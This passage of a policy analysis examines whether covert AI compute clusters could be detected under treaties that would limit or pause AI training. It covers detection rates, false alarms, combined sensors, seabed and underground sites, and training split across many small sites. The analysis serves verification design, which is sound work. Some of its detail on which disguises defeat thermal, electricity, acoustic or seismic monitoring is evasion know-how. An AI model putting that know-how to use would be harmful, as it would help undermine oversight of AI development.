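| *Keep the Future Human* | License | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 1,010 | 1 MW | 10 times smaller |
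| *A Narrow Path* | Ban | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10,100 | 10 MW | About the same |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Ban | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 101,000 | 100 MW | 10 times larger |

Outsiders could probably find a cluster that broke either ban if the operator wasn't hiding it. They probably couldn't find one just large enough to need a license or registration. If the operator was hiding the cluster and the detection limit rose to 100,000, the ban in *Keep the Future Human* would be the only rule whose violations a search could be expected to find.

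Proposals also limit the total computing in a training run, but an operator can reach such a limit slowly on a cluster too small to find. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the peak speed, as Scher and colleagues do. It would reach the limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, 10²⁵ FLOP, in 12 days. Both *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take the same cluster more than three years. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach that limit in four months.

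### Ten clusters among a million buildings

Suppose 10 hidden clusters of 0.1 MW are scattered among a million buildings, and a verifier has a test with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. No published method is known to work nearly that well on clusters so small. The test would flag 9 of the 10 clusters, along with about 10,000 buildings that contain no cluster. Inspectors who visited every flagged building would find an average of one cluster per 1,100 visits.

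Even a perfect detection rate would add only one cluster to the list of flagged buildings. For half of those buildings to contain clusters, the verifier would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 110,000.

A large country could perhaps inspect 10,000 addresses on its own territory, but rival governments allow each other far fewer visits. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites the 18 nuclear inspections a year that the United States and Russia agreed to. At that rate, inspecting all 10,000 addresses would take 556 years.

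A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret too. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a hidden cluster. If a search with a 90% detection rate finds nothing, its estimate should fall to about 2%. If the detection rate is only 30%, the estimate should fall to 15%, which probably wouldn't reassure anyone who was already worried.

### Do several weak methods add up to a strong one?

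If three methods each find 30% of clusters and are independent, together they would find about 66%, because the chance that all three miss a particular cluster is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%.

False alarms also add up across methods. If each method has a 1% false-alarm rate and inspectors follow up every alarm, they will visit almost 30,000 buildings with no covert cluster for every million screened.

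The verifier could instead visit only the buildings that fail several tests. With two independent tests like the one above, about 8 of the 10 clusters and 100 innocent buildings would fail both. With three, about 7 clusters and 1 innocent building would fail all three, which would practically solve the problem.

Real tests are unlikely to be that independent. A cold store runs its cooling all night, so a thermal test and an electricity test could easily both flag it. If 5,000 of the 10,000 innocent buildings on the first list were like this, a second test would leave more than 5,000 innocent buildings instead of 100.

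The same clusters may also escape every method. Suppose 30% of operators are careless, and each of three methods catches all the careless operators and none of the careful ones. Each method then catches 30% of operators, and using all three together still catches only 30%.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent, because a building that looks normal from above may still use a suspicious amount of power. This holds for a cluster in a furniture warehouse, but not for one in a former cold store, where both the cooling equipment and the electricity use would look normal. A government hiding its own cluster can defeat several methods at once, because it controls the utility, the customs service and the police.

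Combining detection methods works better when they depend on different things. Heat and electricity use both measure the same energy. A missing chip serial number or a tip from an unhappy employee depends little on what the building looks like. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends several separate layers of checks partly for this reason. Even separate layers can fail together, because someone who buys smuggled chips with cash avoids both the chip register and the banks.

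### Clusters under the sea or underground

Some hiding places create new evidence. Teague and his co-authors made rough estimates of how well different sensors would detect a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, one of the more unusual hiding places.

Thermal cameras would probably miss its 150 to 200 MW of heat, because currents would spread the heat through a large volume of water. According to the study, a current of 17 centimeters per second could keep surface warming to about 0.3°C, which is within the natural variation of sea temperature. In calm water such as a lake, the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C, so an operator would have to avoid the sheltered places where building is easiest.

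Underwater microphones might do slightly better. The cluster's transformers would hum steadily at 100 or 120 hertz, and a microphone could probably detect this from 5 to 20 kilometers away. A country's territorial waters extend about 22 kilometers from its coast, so another government would usually have to place the microphone inside them. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the sound alone wouldn't identify a data center. An underwater drone could image the site with sonar, but an alert navy might well detect the drone.

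The operator would be easiest to detect during construction. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes much the same skills as building large pressure-resistant hulls for computers. About 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cable such a cluster would need. Satellites can monitor the shipyards and track the ships, including those with their tracking transponders switched off. Detection at this stage would fail if the operator had laid the cable before the agreement began or could disguise it as an ordinary commercial project.

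Repairs would give the verifier more chances to detect a covert cluster. Meta's Llama 3 training run had an interruption about once every three hours. Many faults in training clusters need a technician to replug or clean a part, so a seabed cluster would need frequent visits by ship or a lot of spare equipment.

Teague et al. conclude that a state would find it easier to run a covert cluster underground or in a building disguised as ordinary industry. An underground site is much easier to repair, and its construction can pass for mining. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that seismic sensors could pick up vibrations from an underground site's fans and compressors. The sensors have to be close by, though, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country. The operator could also dampen the vibrations.

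The difficulties of running a cluster at sea mostly affect large training runs. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft kept a capsule of 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, and fewer than 1% failed. The capsule drew 240 kW, enough for about 200 H100s. A small cluster could therefore probably work underwater, but someone with 16 chips would have little reason to put them there, because a rented shop would hide them at least as well and wouldn't require a crane barge.

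### Work split across many sites

A developer could also split a large training job across many small sites, and Rahman estimates that this could produce models that exceed every proposed training limit without any site having to register. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates far beyond published experiments, by a factor of up to 250 in one respect. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures uncertain for the largest runs.

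The paper then rates six possible countermeasures and recommends the first four in the table.

| Countermeasure | Effect on companies and other non-state groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
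| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

These are again one researcher's judgments, but the reasons for rejecting the last two are convincing. The sites would need less bandwidth than the average American home connection provides, so a speed limit that stopped them would also severely slow everyone else's internet. The volume of their encrypted traffic would also look normal.

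A chip register should work better against split training than against most other kinds of evasion. Training across many sites is less efficient than training at one, so the developer needs more chips, and more of them would be missing from the register. Old chips are again the register's weakness, because a split training run can mix them with newer ones.

Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site that uses them can hold a much larger model without exceeding a limit on computing speed. To cover such sites, Rahman proposes registering any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that this would force a developer to run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run by about 50%. MIRI's draft now contains the same memory limit.

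A state might be willing to pay 50% more, but the additional sites would increase its risk of exposure. If inspectors or informants have a 1% chance of exposing each site in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that they expose at least one is 18% with 20 sites and 63% with 100. Evidence from one site can lead inspectors to the rest. Rahman advises inspectors to coordinate their visits, because some training methods can continue after losing a few sites.

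The memory limit is much less effective against someone who only wants to run a stolen model. Mistral Large 4 fits just below the limit at 8-bit precision. But Kimi K3 doesn't fit even at 4 bits, so anyone holding all of it in a single cluster's memory would have to register.

### Can searchers keep up?

The limit of 10,000 may be too pessimistic. Intelligence agencies have sharper images than the public, and can combine them with intercepted messages and informants' reports. They found Iran's Fordow plant while it was being built. Police and utilities have found thousands of illegal cryptocurrency mines that each drew far less than 1 MW, although many of those miners were stealing electricity.

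None of this shows how small an AI cluster the agencies could find abroad. Scher and colleagues' plan relies heavily on intelligence, but they say only that agencies can probably locate data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The plan relies on domestic authorities to find smaller ones, which is reasonable if the government wants them found but doesn't help if the government is hiding them.

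Better algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed to train a model of a given ability. At the threefold yearly improvement that Rahman cites, the hardware needed falls tenfold in about two years, so a verifier's methods would have to become ten times as sensitive to keep up.

An agreement could slow this by restricting AI research. Rahman assumes that algorithms would still improve by 50% a year under the MIRI draft. At that rate, the same tenfold fall would take almost six years. The 50% figure follows discussions with the people who wrote the draft, and it is untested because nobody has tried such restrictions.

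Chips matter as well as algorithms. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper that models a US-China pause in AI development, points out that computing capacity keeps growing even if both countries comply. A secret project that starts late in the pause can therefore catch up with the frozen frontier in less time than one that starts early. A limit on chip production, which the MIRI draft allows for, would reduce this problem.

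Most of this debate is about training new models. In *Is a pause enforceable?*, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a pause looks enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A reader replied that some pause proposals would still let people use existing models, which would make monitoring harder because a busy cluster wouldn't be suspicious in itself.

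A thief can run a stolen model on a cluster far below the detection limit. Mistral Large 4 needs 16 H100s, and Kimi K3, a larger model, needs 32. Even if intelligence agencies could find clusters a tenth the size that open research suggests, their limit would be 1,000 H100-equivalents, about 60 times what Mistral Large 4 needs and 30 times what Kimi K3 needs.
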